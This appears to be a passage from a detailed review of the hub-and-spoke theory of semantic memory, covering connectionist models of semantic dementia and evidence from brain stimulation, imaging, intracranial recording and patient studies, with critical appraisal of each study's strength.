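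Activity in this network circulates because the connections run both ways. The sight of a canary activates hub units, which activate verbal units, which then change the hub's activity. Eventually the network settles, meaning that its activity stops changing. This stable state is called an attractor because the network reaches it from a range of nearby states, much as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Each object the network has learned has its own attractor.

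Rogers and colleagues let the model learn its own hub patterns, then measured the distances between them. Animals were well apart from man-made objects, and birds were well apart from mammals. The pattern for the word "bird" was close to those for particular birds, such as chicken and raven. These groupings were expected, since the training patterns had them in both modalities. The hub also arranged fruits in a way that neither modality does on its own. Fruits formed their own group, as they did in the verbal patterns, but that group was considerably closer to man-made objects than to animals, which reflects how fruits look. This arrangement arises because objects with shared features cause similar changes to the weights during training, whichever layer those features belong to.

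However, the 2004 network has only two spokes, so a hub for all modalities is the same thing as a convergence zone for one pair. The network therefore shows that a shared layer can learn similarities that neither modality contains, but it can't show that one hub is better than several.

### Removing connections

To imitate semantic dementia, Rogers and colleagues deleted the network's connections at random. Every connection starts or ends in the hub, so all the damage affects the hub or its links to the spokes. They compared the damaged network with 15 patients, who had completed 57 naming sessions in total, with 48 drawings in each. They divided the sessions into four groups by accuracy. The network's accuracy, averaged over 100 random lesions at each level of damage, matched the four groups most closely when it had lost 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of its connections.

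Rogers and colleagues chose those percentages to match the total number of errors, so the test is whether the kinds of error also match, and they did. As damage grew, both the patients and the network more often failed to give any name. Overly general names such as "animal" also increased, but less steeply. Wrong names from the same domain, such as "horse" for a zebra, increased at first and then declined in the most impaired group. Names from the wrong domain, such as "car" for a horse, stayed rare.

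In the invented example, suppose the hub has enough units to separate all four objects, and its patterns lie along a line, with the banana at 1, the egg at 3, the candle at 7 and the ball at 9. The network has learned to produce "you can eat it" anywhere below 5, but "it grows in bunches" and the name "banana" only below 2. Now damage moves the banana's pattern from 1 to 2.5. The network still produces "you can eat it", because 2.5 is well below 5, but it no longer produces the name or the fact about bunches. The closest attractor is now the egg's, so as the network settles it may move on to 3 and call the banana an egg. In a delayed copy, made after the picture is removed, it would draw something round.

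The pattern would have to move past 5 to lose the fact that a banana is edible. Shared features survive when distinctive ones are lost because they are correct across a broader region of the hub's patterns. Severe damage merges the attractors at 1 and 3 into a single attractor for food. No individual name belongs there, so the wrong names disappear too, and the only responses left are silence or a general name. Rogers and colleagues give essentially this account for zebras and horses.

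The account also predicts that damage will produce more wrong names for animals and more failures to give any name for man-made objects. Animals resemble one another more than man-made objects do, so their patterns are closer together and a drifting pattern is more likely to reach a neighbouring attractor. The patients' errors closely matched this prediction.

A prediction about fruit was much less obvious. Patients are normally better at general sorting than at finer sorting. But if fruits lie close to man-made objects in the hub, damage should make fruits especially hard to classify as living things. The most severely impaired patients scored at or below chance when they sorted pictures of fruits and vegetables as living or man-made. They made almost no mistakes when the choices were land animals, air creatures, and fruits and vegetables. The same test with written words gave a less clear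 result, but few severely impaired patients took it. Some of the effect may arise because it is slightly odd to ask whether a picked apple is "living", but a theory without the network probably would not have led anyone to look for the effect.

For the drawing test, Rogers and colleagues scored three patients' drawings of 56 objects against a list of 279 visual features. The patients and the network almost never left out features common to a whole domain, such as an animal's eyes, but often left out distinctive ones. Common features were also the most likely to appear where they didn't belong. Unlike the patients, the network left out a larger share of the features of man-made objects than of animals.

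### An attempt to rebuild the network

Guest and Cooper wanted to extend this network to other disorders, and first rebuilt it from the published description. They generated their own training patterns with the same statistics as the originals. The rebuilt network learned as the original had. When they gave it a general name such as "bird", it produced the average features of the birds that shared the name.

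Damaging the network gave very different results. With anywhere from 10% to 70% of its connections removed, its most common naming error was a name from the wrong domain, which patients almost never produce. Guest and Cooper changed how active a name unit had to be to count as a response, but this didn't improve the fit. The network's ability to sort pictures into animals and man-made objects declined towards chance, whereas patients keep this ability until late in the illness. Like patients, it did worse at drawing from a name than at delayed copying. But at most levels of damage it added more wrong features to man-made objects than to animals, the reverse of what patients do.

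Guest and Cooper doubt that they made a mistake, and suggest that the result depends on some detail of the learning method or on the random starting weights. They trained their network with a lower learning rate than Rogers and colleagues (0.001 rather than 0.005) and for longer (15,000 cycles rather than 400). Rogers and colleagues also made the weights shrink slightly throughout training so that none grew disproportionately large, and Guest and Cooper don't mention doing the same. Their network may have come to rely on a few very large weights, so that deleting one would do a lot of harm, but this is only a guess. If the match with patients depends on such a detail, having a hub isn't enough to produce patients' errors.

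The replication doesn't affect the argument about learning, because the rebuilt network learned the concepts through its shared layer. The reasoning about broad and narrow regions still holds, but only if the hub keeps the major domains far enough apart that damage seldom moves a pattern from one to another. The original network met that condition, and the rebuilt one presumably didn't. Guest and Cooper recommend that modellers report results from many trained networks rather than one, but their own preliminary results also seem to come from a single network.

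The 2004 network also captures only similarity based on shared features. It places a robin close to a canary, but a knife and butter are related despite sharing hardly any features, and abstract words refer to nothing visible. Some researchers therefore propose a second system in the parietal lobe for things that go together. Hoffman and colleagues kept a single hub and changed the training. Their network learns what things look like, and it also uses a memory of its previous state to learn to predict the next word from context. Words that occur in similar contexts therefore acquire similar patterns, even when they share no visible features. Hoffman and colleagues report that the single hub came to represent both kinds of relationship.

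### Knowing and using

In the hub-and-spoke theory, the hub gives an object the same pattern every time. Using knowledge also requires semantic control, which selects the knowledge that suits the current task. The theory assigns this control to a separate system in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes.

The main evidence that control is separate comes from comparing semantic dementia with semantic aphasia after a stroke. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph compared the two in 2006, with ten patients in each group for picture naming. Both groups fail to answer about equally often, but according to Jackson and colleagues their wrong answers differ. A patient with semantic aphasia may say "acorn" for a squirrel or "has stripes" for a zebra, while a patient with semantic dementia is more likely to call the squirrel an animal and the zebra a horse.

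A patient with semantic aphasia who answers "acorn" for a squirrel has retrieved something true about squirrels that doesn't answer the question. Someone who had lost the concept of a squirrel could hardly make this mistake, because the link with acorns is one of the distinctive facts that patients with semantic dementia lose early. When asked to list birds, patients with semantic aphasia may also lose track of the category and go from robin and sparrow to chicken, and then to pig. Patients with semantic dementia list fewer birds, but most of the ones they list are correct.

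A semantic system therefore has two conflicting requirements. It must represent each concept with the same pattern across contexts, so that learning can accumulate, yet adapt its responses to the context.

### Seven architectures

Jackson and colleagues compared seven networks on both jobs. Each network learned 16 items, and each item had 12 features in each of three modalities, which one can think of as words, images and actions. Within each modality, the strongest pattern of similarity appeared only in that modality. The strongest pattern overall was a different one that ran through all three. A network that relied on any single modality would therefore get the concepts wrong, like someone who grouped scallops with saucers.

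All seven networks had 60 units between input and output and 3,132 adjustable connections, and all trained until every output was within 0.2 of its correct value. They differed only in how the connections were arranged:

- One had direct links between the spokes and no hub.
- One had three pairwise hubs, each serving two modalities.
- One had a single hub, which connected straight to the spokes.
- One had a single deep hub, with an extra layer of units between it and the spokes.
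- One had a deep hub together with pairwise hubs.
- The remaining two were the deep networks, with and without pairwise hubs, plus a few shortcut connections from the spokes straight to the deep hub.

All the networks were equally accurate, so Jackson and colleagues compared them on a different measure, which they call conceptual abstraction. They calculated how similar every pair of items was across all 36 features, and how similar the corresponding patterns were in each group of hidden units. The correlation between the two sets of similarities shows how well that group has captured the concepts, and a network's score is the correlation for its best group.

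The networks first had to produce all of an item's features from input in one modality, as in 2004. Three control units were then added to signal which modalities mattered, and the networks had to take input in one modality and produce the item's features in only one modality, keeping the rest off. The table shows the average change in score for each change in architecture, calculated from the midpoints of the confidence intervals.

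| Change in architecture | Learning concepts only | Learning concepts and using them by context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From direct links to pairwise hubs | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| From pairwise hubs to a single hub | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| From a single hub to a single deep hub | no clear effect | +0.14 |
| Adding pairwise hubs to the deep hub | −0.18 | −0.37 |
| Adding shortcuts to the deep hub | +0.03 | +0.14 |

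The network with a single deep hub and shortcuts performed best on both tasks. When context mattered, it was also the only network whose patterns matched the similarities among concepts significantly better than those among tasks.

The large penalty for adding pairwise hubs is the most useful result for the hub-and-spoke theory. It may be surprising, since extra hubs seem harmless and some theories of the brain combine regional hubs with a general one. *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, a later article that discusses these simulations, explains that the network doesn't need to use the general hub when it has pairwise hubs. Activity can go from words to images by the shorter route, so training does little to make the general hub learn what all the modalities have in common. The three-modality test therefore answers a question that the 2004 network couldn't be used to address.

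The location of control also had a large effect. The score was about 0.32 lower when the control units connected only to the hub than when they connected only to the spokes. Control signals that reach the hub directly make its pattern for an item vary with the task, when that pattern should stay the same across tasks. Depth helps because the extra layer makes the hub less sensitive to context.

The network with direct links learned fastest on both tasks, and on the task with context the winning hub network took roughly 6,000 more passes through the training patterns. An engineer who cared only about accuracy and training time would therefore choose direct links. Networks don't need a hub to get from a picture to a word, but they do seem to need one to form a single representation of what a thing is across all its modalities.

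A defender of the distributed-only view could object that the measure favours hubs. On that view, a concept is the joint activity of all the spokes. After training on the first task, this joint activity matches the correct similarities almost perfectly in every network, because those similarities come from the same features. But the measure only tests for a match within one group of hidden units, where the distributed-only view doesn't predict one. The objection is somewhat convincing for the first task but less so for the second, because the irrelevant spokes have to stay off, which leaves the joint pattern incomplete. Jackson and colleagues also tested how well each network generalised new information from one context to another. They report that the results fully agreed with the abstraction scores, which is better evidence for a hub than the scores themselves.

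Finally, Jackson and colleagues damaged the winning network in two ways. To imitate semantic dementia, they deleted between 10% and 35% of the connections to, from and within the hub. To imitate semantic aphasia, they added random noise to the control units, in amounts that produced the same number of errors. Both kinds of damage caused about the same number of omissions, but damage to the hub produced more features that suited the task but were wrong for the item, like "horse" for a zebra, while damage to control produced more features that the task hadn't called for, which they compare to "acorn" for a squirrel.

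The network's intrusion errors only loosely resemble a patient's saying "acorn". Its control units signal only which modality to use, so an intrusion occurs when, for example, an action feature becomes active in a task that requires a word. A patient who says "acorn" has responded in the right modality but with the wrong word. The network does show that damage to knowledge and damage to control can cause the same number of errors but different kinds. However, its control system is too simple to reproduce the error that best distinguishes the patients.

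## What do stimulation, recording and imaging of the brain add?

A modeller can damage only a network's hub, but semantic dementia harms the whole ATL to some degree and may also disturb other regions that look normal on a scan. Binney, Embleton and colleagues (2010), in *The Ventral and Inferolateral Aspects of the Anterior Temporal Lobe*, give this lack of precision as one reason to look for evidence in healthy people. Patients' scores also can't show when processing went wrong, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the failure came after a tenth of a second or a full second.

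Other methods fill some of these gaps. Some interfere with the brain, while others only observe it. If interfering with a region impairs a task, the region is necessary for doing that task normally. Observing activity in a region during the task shows only a correlation, because the activity may be a by-product.

| Method | What researchers do | What it adds to patient studies | Kind of evidence |
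| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | Disrupt a small area through the scalp for a few minutes | A comparison of the same healthy person with and without the disruption | Necessity |
| PET and functional MRI | Measure changes in blood flow or blood oxygen | Which parts of a healthy ATL are active | Correlation |
| Recording from implanted electrodes | Measure voltage at the surface of the brain | Timing, to the millisecond | Correlation |
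| Stimulation through implanted electrodes | Pass current into the cortex | Access to the underside of the ATL | Necessity |
| Connection studies | Trace nerve fibres, or measure which regions vary together | How a hub could communicate with spokes | Correlation |

### Slowing the ATL in healthy people

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a researcher holds a coil against the scalp, and its magnetic pulses induce electric currents in the cortex underneath. Ten minutes at one pulse per second leaves that patch of cortex less responsive for a short time. The volunteer does a task during this time, and the researcher compares the results with the same person's performance without stimulation. The effect is mild, and volunteers get slower but rarely make more mistakes.

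*Anterior temporal lobes mediate semantic representation* (Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph, 2007) applied this method to the side of the ATL. In one test, synonym judgement, a person sees a word such as "rogue" and picks the closest in meaning from "scoundrel", "polka" and "gasket". In the control task, the person sees a number and picks the closest in value from three others. According to Binney and colleagues' summary, stimulation slowed synonym judgement and picture naming but had no effect on number tests of matched difficulty.

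The number task is a good control because if the pulses had only made people tired or uncomfortable, they should have slowed both tasks. Volunteers were typically a little slower and less accurate with the numbers even without stimulation, so ease doesn't explain why the pulses didn't slow that task. Semantic dementia also usually spares simple knowledge of numbers, so the volunteers resembled patients in this respect.

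A later experiment, *The role of the anterior temporal lobes*, tested 12 people on the same two tasks after stimulation of the left or the right temporal pole. Stimulation on either side slowed synonym judgement but did not affect number judgement. Calculated from the published statistics, the effect size (the average slowing divided by how much the slowing varied between people) was about 2.2 for the left side and 1.4 for the right. Both are very large by the usual rule of thumb, which counts 0.8 as large, but small published experiments tend to exaggerate effects.

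*Mapping the Dynamic Network Interactions Underpinning Cognition* reports a less clear result from ten people, using a faster pattern of pulses. Stimulation over the left ATL slowed synonym judgement in nine of them, with an effect size of about 0.9, and had no reliable effect on number judgement. But the overall test of whether the effect depended on both task and site was not significant, so the evidence that the slowing was specific to meaning at that site is weaker than it seems from the nine people who slowed down.

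### Tools and animals

The same three researchers used TMS to test the hub and a spoke in the same people in *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph, 2010). They stimulated three sites in nine volunteers: the left ATL; the left inferior parietal lobule, an area towards the back of the brain that helps people know how to handle objects; and the occipital pole, at the very back of the head, which served as a control. Before and after each ten-minute round of stimulation, the volunteers named 100 pictures and read aloud 50 six-digit numbers.

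Three theories predict different effects of brain stimulation on naming. On the distributed-only view, stimulating the anterior temporal lobe (ATL) shouldn't affect naming. If the hub alone holds concepts and other areas only carry information in and out, parietal stimulation shouldn't affect the naming of one kind of thing more than another. The hub-and-spoke theory predicts that ATL stimulation will slow the naming of everything, while parietal stimulation will slow the naming only of things people know partly through handling them.

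To test this, they picked 35 living and 35 non-living things from the pictures, matched for familiarity, word frequency and visual complexity. They also picked 16 pairs of man-made objects, with one object in each pair rated much easier to manipulate than the other. The table gives effect sizes calculated from their statistics as before.

| Site | Living things | Non-living things | Objects people handle | Objects people handle less |
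| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left ATL | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Left parietal | no reliable effect | 1.03 | 1.40 | no reliable effect |
| Occipital (control) | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

This is the pattern the hub-and-spoke theory predicts. It also helps to reconcile findings from two groups of patients. Some people with brain damage lose knowledge of mainly one category, while people with semantic dementia lose knowledge of nearly everything. Researchers had wondered whether the difference came from the choice of test items or from how the brain reorganises after damage. Pobric and colleagues produced both patterns in the same healthy people, using the same pictures, by moving the stimulation coil.

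The experiment tested nine people, and its four ATL effects only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The contrast between living and non-living things is statistically sound, because Pobric and colleagues found that the effect of stimulation depended on site and category together. For manipulability, they report only that the effect depended on the site. The claim that parietal stimulation spares less manipulable objects therefore rests on a significant effect for one group of objects and a non-significant effect for the other, which is weak evidence that the effects differ.

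Pobric and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that these rule out the other models. On the distributed-only view, the left ATL could store names, so disrupting it would slow all naming even if there were no hub. The number-reading task doesn't exclude this, because people can read digits aloud without first identifying a pictured thing. Synonym judgement is better evidence against it because the task requires no speech, but it still uses words. The parietal result is harder for the hub-only view to explain. Naming a picture of a hammer uses the same vision and speech as naming a picture of a dog, so disrupting visual input or speech output should have affected both.

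Some patients with herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, seem to contradict the ATL result. The infection can damage the ATLs and leave people much worse at recognising living things than man-made ones. Pobric and colleagues reply that it damages the inner side of the temporal lobes more than semantic dementia does, whereas they stimulated the outer side.

### What the pulses disturb

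TMS affects more of the brain than the area under the coil. Binney and Lambon Ralph (2015), in *Using a combination of fMRI and anterior temporal lobe rTMS*, scanned people to see how stimulating one ATL changed activity elsewhere. Activity fell at the stimulated site and in three other semantic regions on the same side of the brain. When ATL stimulation slows a task, the direct cause could therefore be reduced activity in one of those other regions. The ATL must still play a part, since the disturbance starts there, but the slowing doesn't prove that the ATL itself holds the knowledge.

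Activity rose in the ATL on the opposite side. Binney and Lambon Ralph interpret this as compensation, which would help to explain why TMS only slows people down and why surgery on one ATL causes much milder problems than disease in both. But the increased activity doesn't prove that the opposite ATL was compensating. To test that, researchers would have to disrupt both sides at once and see whether performance got much worse.

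It is also uncertain how closely a few minutes of disruption resembles semantic dementia. In *Cognitive and Anatomical Underpinnings of the Conceptual Knowledge for Common Objects*, stimulation of the left ATL caused no overall impairment when people matched objects and faces, but it slowed them on some items, depending on how closely related in meaning the items were. Familiarity made no difference, although it is one of the best predictors of what patients with semantic dementia still know. The paper compares this pattern to that of patients who have trouble accessing their knowledge rather than patients who have lost it. This seems reasonable, because knowledge that returns within the hour wasn't lost. TMS can show that the ATL is necessary for using concepts quickly, but the evidence that it stores knowledge comes mainly from semantic dementia.

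Two further studies varied the side or the frequency of stimulation. Woollams, Lindley and colleagues (2017), in *Laterality of anterior temporal lobe repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation*, report that how much the pulses disrupt picture naming depends on which ATL receives them. Patients with more atrophy on the left likewise have more trouble producing words than understanding them, and a common explanation is that the left ATL has stronger connections to the brain's speech areas. Jung and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *Enhancing vs. inhibiting semantic performance with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, compared 1 pulse per second with 20 to test whether faster stimulation might improve semantic performance rather than impair it. They controlled for practice, which would otherwise make people faster in later sessions regardless of stimulation. The effects depended on both the frequency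 and the task, so ATL stimulation has no single expected effect.

### Why scanners missed the lower ATL

For many years brain imaging seemed to contradict the evidence from patients. When healthy people did semantic tasks in a scanner, researchers saw activity in frontal, parietal and more posterior temporal regions, but often little or none in the ATL. Lambon Ralph says this lack of observed activity is not evidence that the ATL was uninvolved.

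Much of the problem was physical. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen by detecting radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. The ATL lies close to boundaries between air and bone, where the field is uneven. Nuclei within one small cube of tissue spin at slightly different rates and fall out of step, so their signals partly cancel. The uneven field also moves signals to the wrong place in the image, because the method for locating them relies on a regular field. The scanner can therefore fail to detect activity in the lower ATL.

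PET (positron emission tomography) doesn't have this problem because it detects the decay of an injected radioactive tracer, which an uneven magnetic field doesn't affect. Devlin and colleagues (2000), in *Susceptibility-induced loss of signal*, compared PET and fMRI on a semantic task, and PET detected ATL activity that fMRI missed. The absence of ATL activity in other fMRI studies was therefore poor evidence against a hub.

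Two common experimental choices made semantic activity even harder to detect. Many studies scanned only part of the brain and cut off some of the temporal lobes. Many also measured activity against a baseline of rest. People lying in a scanner with nothing to do tend to think about things like their plans, which draws on semantic memory, so subtracting rest can remove the activity researchers want to find.

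Binney and colleagues corrected all of these problems. They used a kind of scan in which an extra radio pulse brings the nuclei back into step. Before the main experiment, they took short scans in which the distortion ran in opposite directions. A point that appears too far to the left in one image appears too far to the right in the other, so comparing the two shows its true position. They then applied the same correction to all 465 images from the main experiment. They scanned the whole brain and compared synonym judgement with both number judgement and rest.

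Fourteen healthy people did 24 blocks of each task, with four questions in each 20-second block. Earlier experiments had given the same questions to patients with semantic dementia and to volunteers after TMS, so differences between the methods couldn't come from the task. Comparing the three methods, Binney and colleagues concluded that the important parts of the ATL include two neighbouring strips on its underside, the anterior fusiform gyrus and the anterior inferior temporal gyrus, and a groove higher up on its outer side. TMS couldn't have found the two strips that imaging showed on the underside, because the coil can't reach them.

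By itself, this result is a correlation, and it concerns only written words. Later studies with improved scans also found ATL activity for pictures and environmental sounds, as expected if the region is transmodal. A pooled analysis of 164 older fMRI and PET studies found a small area of activity on the underside of the ATL, even though most of those studies weren't designed to detect it.

Imaging studies can also miss the hub because of how they compare categories. Researchers often subtract activity for animals from activity for man-made objects, or the reverse. This is a good way to find spokes, but a hub that serves every category should be about equally active for both, so the subtraction would remove it even if the scanner were perfect. Lang Chen, in *Précis of White matter connectivity explains category-specific brain activation and impairment*, pooled 73 such comparisons. Man-made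 objects produced more activity in the lateral parietal cortex, in line with the TMS result for handling, and on the inner side of the posterior fusiform gyrus. Animals produced more on the outer side of that gyrus. The lower ATL didn't appear, and Chen had to add it to his map based on other evidence.

### Electrodes on the brain

Before operating on someone with epilepsy or a tumour, surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the surface of the brain to find out where the seizures start and which areas to avoid cutting. This gives researchers a rare chance to both record from and stimulate the underside of the ATL in the same person.

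Shimotake, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Direct Exploration of the Role of the Ventral Anterior Temporal Lobe*, studied six Japanese patients, five with electrodes on the left side and one on the right. They first recorded voltages while the patients named 100 line drawings, half of animals and half of non-living things, in four sessions. Then they passed current into the cortex for four or five seconds at a time, at 50 pulses per second, while the patients did six tasks: naming pictures, matching written words to pictures, following spoken commands, reading a paragraph of a children's story, and reading single words in each of two Japanese scripts.

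Electrical stimulation of the anterior fusiform gyrus and the adjoining inferior temporal gyrus had much stronger effects than TMS does. In one patient, current between two fusiform electrodes stopped him from naming pictures, matching words to pictures, following spoken commands and reading words in kanji, but he could still read words in kana. A kanji character stands for a word or a meaningful part of one, whereas kana characters stand for sounds, so a person can read kana aloud without understanding it. He could evidently still see print and speak, which suggests that the current had interrupted his access to meaning. His ability to read a paragraph containing both kanji and kana fits this explanation less well, though the story may have helped him guess the words.

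In the same patient, stimulating any of four sites on the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus disrupted at most two of the six tasks, so the shock of being stimulated can't explain the effect at the fusiform site. The fusiform site also gave one of the strongest responses when he named pictures without stimulation, so recording and stimulation both implicated the same place. Across the patients, the critical area lay between 3.8 and 5.2 cm back from the temporal pole.

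This is the most direct evidence that the underside of the ATL is necessary for semantic tasks, and it doesn't depend on a degenerative disease that might have spread. But the patients' brains were still abnormal. Shimotake and colleagues checked that seizures began outside the anterior fusiform gyrus in every patient with epilepsy, and the five patients with left-sided electrodes scored at least 90% on naming and matching without stimulation. Even so, years of seizures may have altered how their brains process language. A current strong enough to stop someone naming a picture may also travel along nerve fibres to other regions. Only one patient had electrodes on the right, in a narrow strip, so the study provides little evidence about that side of the hub. Every task involved reading, speech or spoken words, so the study didn't test nonverbal tasks such as matching a sound to a picture.

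### From coarse to fine

Voltages recorded during naming show when a region responds. Of the five left-sided patients studied by Shimotake and colleagues, three had a first peak 230 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and all five had a later peak at 310 to 450 milliseconds. These peaks don't show what the region is coding, because it might respond equally strongly to a duck and a hammer.

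Chen, Shimotake and colleagues (2016), in *The 'when' and 'where' of semantic coding in the anterior temporal lobe*, tested whether patterns of activity in the ATL code meaning. If so, a duck and a goose should produce more similar patterns than a duck and a hammer. Ten patients with implanted electrodes named pictures, and for every pair of pictures the researchers compared how similar the voltage patterns were with how similar the pictured things are in meaning. On the underside of the ATL, things closer in meaning produced more similar patterns from about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The similarity between patterns did not follow how alike the pictures looked or their names sounded.

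This is close to a direct test of the claim that the hub codes similarity of meaning. But the study shows only that information about meaning is present in the ATL, and another region could have computed the similarities and sent them there. Every item was also a picture, so the match doesn't show that a spoken word would produce the same pattern.

According to *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph et al., 2017), a coarse distinction such as living versus non-living may be available in the lower ATL as early as 120 milliseconds, while more detailed information arrives from about 250 milliseconds. This order resembles semantic dementia in reverse, since patients lose the detail first. A network with attractors could produce both patterns, because its activity enters the broad region for animals before the narrower one for ducks as it settles.

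The signal at 120 milliseconds is less clearly semantic than the one at 250 milliseconds. Animals tend to have curved outlines, faces and legs, so a visual area could separate them from tools by appearance alone. The early difference might therefore be visual information passing through the ATL. Chen, Shimotake and colleagues' control for visual similarity supports a semantic interpretation of the code at 250 milliseconds, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier signal is semantic.

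The code also changes as the brain processes the picture. Rogers, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, tested the behaviour of a simulated semantic network against electrode recordings. They trained a computer program to tell from brain activity at one moment whether a picture showed something living, then tested it on activity from other moments. If a patch of cortex always became more active for animals, a program trained at one time would keep working later. The code was partly stable in this way towards the back of the temporal lobe. Further forward it changed quickly, so the same activity could mean "living" at one moment and something else soon afterwards.

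In the simulation, the hub behaves in this way because its units exchange activity with all the spokes while the network settles. The code is the whole pattern of activity at a given moment, and no single unit stands for "living". Rogers, Cox and colleagues point out that such a code would be hard to detect with common imaging methods. An fMRI image blurs together several seconds of activity, so a response that favours animals and then objects within half a second could average out to nothing. Better scans of the lower ATL can therefore recover the signal from that region and still not show how it encodes meaning.

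### Connections between the hub and the spokes

A hub needs pathways to the regions it connects. Rogers and colleagues assumed in their 2004 network that the ATL had such pathways, although there was little direct evidence about them in people. Later studies of monkeys and humans largely supported the assumption. Lambon Ralph describes inputs to the ATL from visual and auditory regions behind it, and from smell and emotion regions on its inner side and further forward.

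Bajada, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes*, mapped connections across the whole temporal lobe in 24 healthy people. They used a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water, which travels more easily along nerve fibres than across them. From each point in the temporal lobe, a program simulated 10,000 paths that followed the likely direction of the fibres. It recorded where the paths went to build a profile of that point's connections to the rest of the brain.

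The researchers then measured the similarity *A*ᵢⱼ between the profiles of every pair of points *i* and *j*. Laplacian eigenmapping gives each point a coordinate *x* that keeps the sum of *A*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² small, while preventing the points from all collapsing into one place. Points with similar connections therefore end up close together. Repeating this for three independent coordinates produces a three-dimensional map in which distance reflects differences in connections rather than physical distance in the brain.

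The hippocampus, which is important for episodic memory, lay far from everything else on this map. Areas close to the primary visual and auditory regions lay at the edges of the remaining cluster, and the underside and front of the ATL lay near its centre. The map had no sharp boundaries, which fits a graded hub better than one with a distinct border. Bajada and colleagues conclude that the connections of the temporal lobe converge on the lower ATL.

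A point at the centre of the map has a connection profile that differs least, on average, from all the others. That could be because it receives fibres from every sensory area, or because its connections are rather unremarkable. The conclusion follows only if the first explanation is right. The analysis also mapped only points in the temporal lobe, so it couldn't have found a better-connected centre elsewhere, such as in the parietal lobe. And because water moves both ways along a fibre, the method can't show which way signals travel.

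Functional imaging can test whether the pathways are in use. Chiou and Lambon Ralph (2019), in *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components*, scanned 20 people with a method that improves the signal from the lower ATL. In one experiment, people saw two objects and picked the electrical one. Some pairs belonged together, like an iron and a shirt, and others didn't, like an iron and a rolling pin. In another, people decided whether the main item in a photograph was living. Some items appeared in a setting that suited them, like a deer in a meadow, and others didn't, like a deer in a kitchen. In both experiments, the correct answer didn't depend on whether the things belonged together.

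When two objects could be used together, ATL activity became more closely coupled with activity in frontal and parietal regions involved in action. When an item suited its setting, ATL activity became more closely coupled with activity in the retrosplenial cortex, a region deep in the brain that responds to places. The ATL therefore seemed to couple more closely with whichever spoke held the relevant knowledge. The pairings affected performance more in people whose coupling changed more and, within individuals, in scanning runs where it changed more.

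Chiou and Lambon Ralph also estimated the direction of influence by fitting models in which activity in one region drives activity in another. They found influence in both directions, but the hub affected the spokes much more strongly than the spokes affected the hub. This fits the idea that the hub fills in missing knowledge, such as what one does with an iron. It is also somewhat puzzling, because the hub is supposed to build its patterns from what the spokes supply. However, adults looking at familiar objects learned those patterns long ago.

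The direction of influence comes from a statistical model rather than an intervention, so the evidence is correlational despite the causal language. The combined TMS and scanning experiment provides stronger causal evidence because the researchers changed activity in the ATL and saw activity fall in other regions. However, those regions were part of the general semantic network, not the action and place regions that Chiou and Lambon Ralph studied. A much more direct test of the hub's influence on a spoke would be to stimulate the ATL while people judge irons and shirts, and measure whether the action regions lose the extra coupling.

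## Is there one hub, and is it in the anterior temporal lobes?

Julie Snowden, who helped to name semantic dementia, doesn't think the disease reveals a hub in the ATLs. In *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019) argue against one using patients' test scores and brain scans, the same kind of evidence that hub theorists use. Some other critics accept that there is a hub but place it elsewhere, while others think the left and right ATLs do different jobs. Hub theorists have revised the theory to answer some of these objections.

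### Which part of the temporal lobe?

Snowden and colleagues studied 32 patients with semantic dementia and 71 with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, a related disease that mainly affects conduct and planning. The patients named 40 pictures and matched each of the 40 printed names to one of four pictures. A neurologist who knew nothing about the patients rated the shrinkage of 15 regions on each side of the brain from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The table shows how shrinkage on the left correlated with test scores in semantic dementia. A correlation near −1 means that greater shrinkage almost always went with a lower score.

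| Region on the left | Naming | Word-picture matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal pole | −0.56 | −0.46 |
| Anterior fusiform gyrus | −0.65 | −0.62 |
| Lateral temporal gyrus | −0.56 | −0.53 |
| Posterior temporal gyrus | −0.33 | −0.27 |

The correlation between the temporal pole and matching just missed statistical significance. Snowden and colleagues conclude that the pole matters for finding names, while understanding depends on regions further back. The patients' errors seem to support this. Patients with more damage at the pole gave more answers like "in Australia" for a kangaroo, which show some knowledge of the animal, while those with more damage to the fusiform gyrus more often said they didn't know.

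The conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 30 patients did the matching test, which is hardly enough to distinguish a correlation of −0.46 from one of −0.62. The posterior temporal gyrus, the furthest back of the four regions, had the weakest relation to understanding. The anterior fusiform gyrus is on the underside of the ATL, where Shimotake and colleagues stopped a patient from following spoken commands by electrically stimulating the cortex. The results are therefore evidence against a hub at the tip of the lobe, but not against one elsewhere in the ATL. Some of the disagreement arises because Snowden and colleagues tend to treat "anterior temporal lobe" and "temporal pole" as the same thing.

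Another difficulty is that damage to a region can correlate strongly with test scores only if it varies between patients. If nearly everyone with semantic dementia has a badly shrunken temporal pole, the correlation will be low however important the pole is. Highly variable damage can also make a region seem more important than it is. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *White matter network underlying semantic processing*, acknowledge that the left fusiform gyrus may have stood out in their earlier study of semantic dementia only because damage there varied so much.

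Xiao and colleagues therefore studied 79 people who had had strokes that left the left fusiform gyrus undamaged. For each brain region, they added up a measure of the condition of every nerve tract leading to it, and tested which regions' totals predicted performance across six semantic tasks. They did this with four measures of tract condition, and the left fusiform gyrus was a significant predictor on three of them. They conclude that it is the hub.

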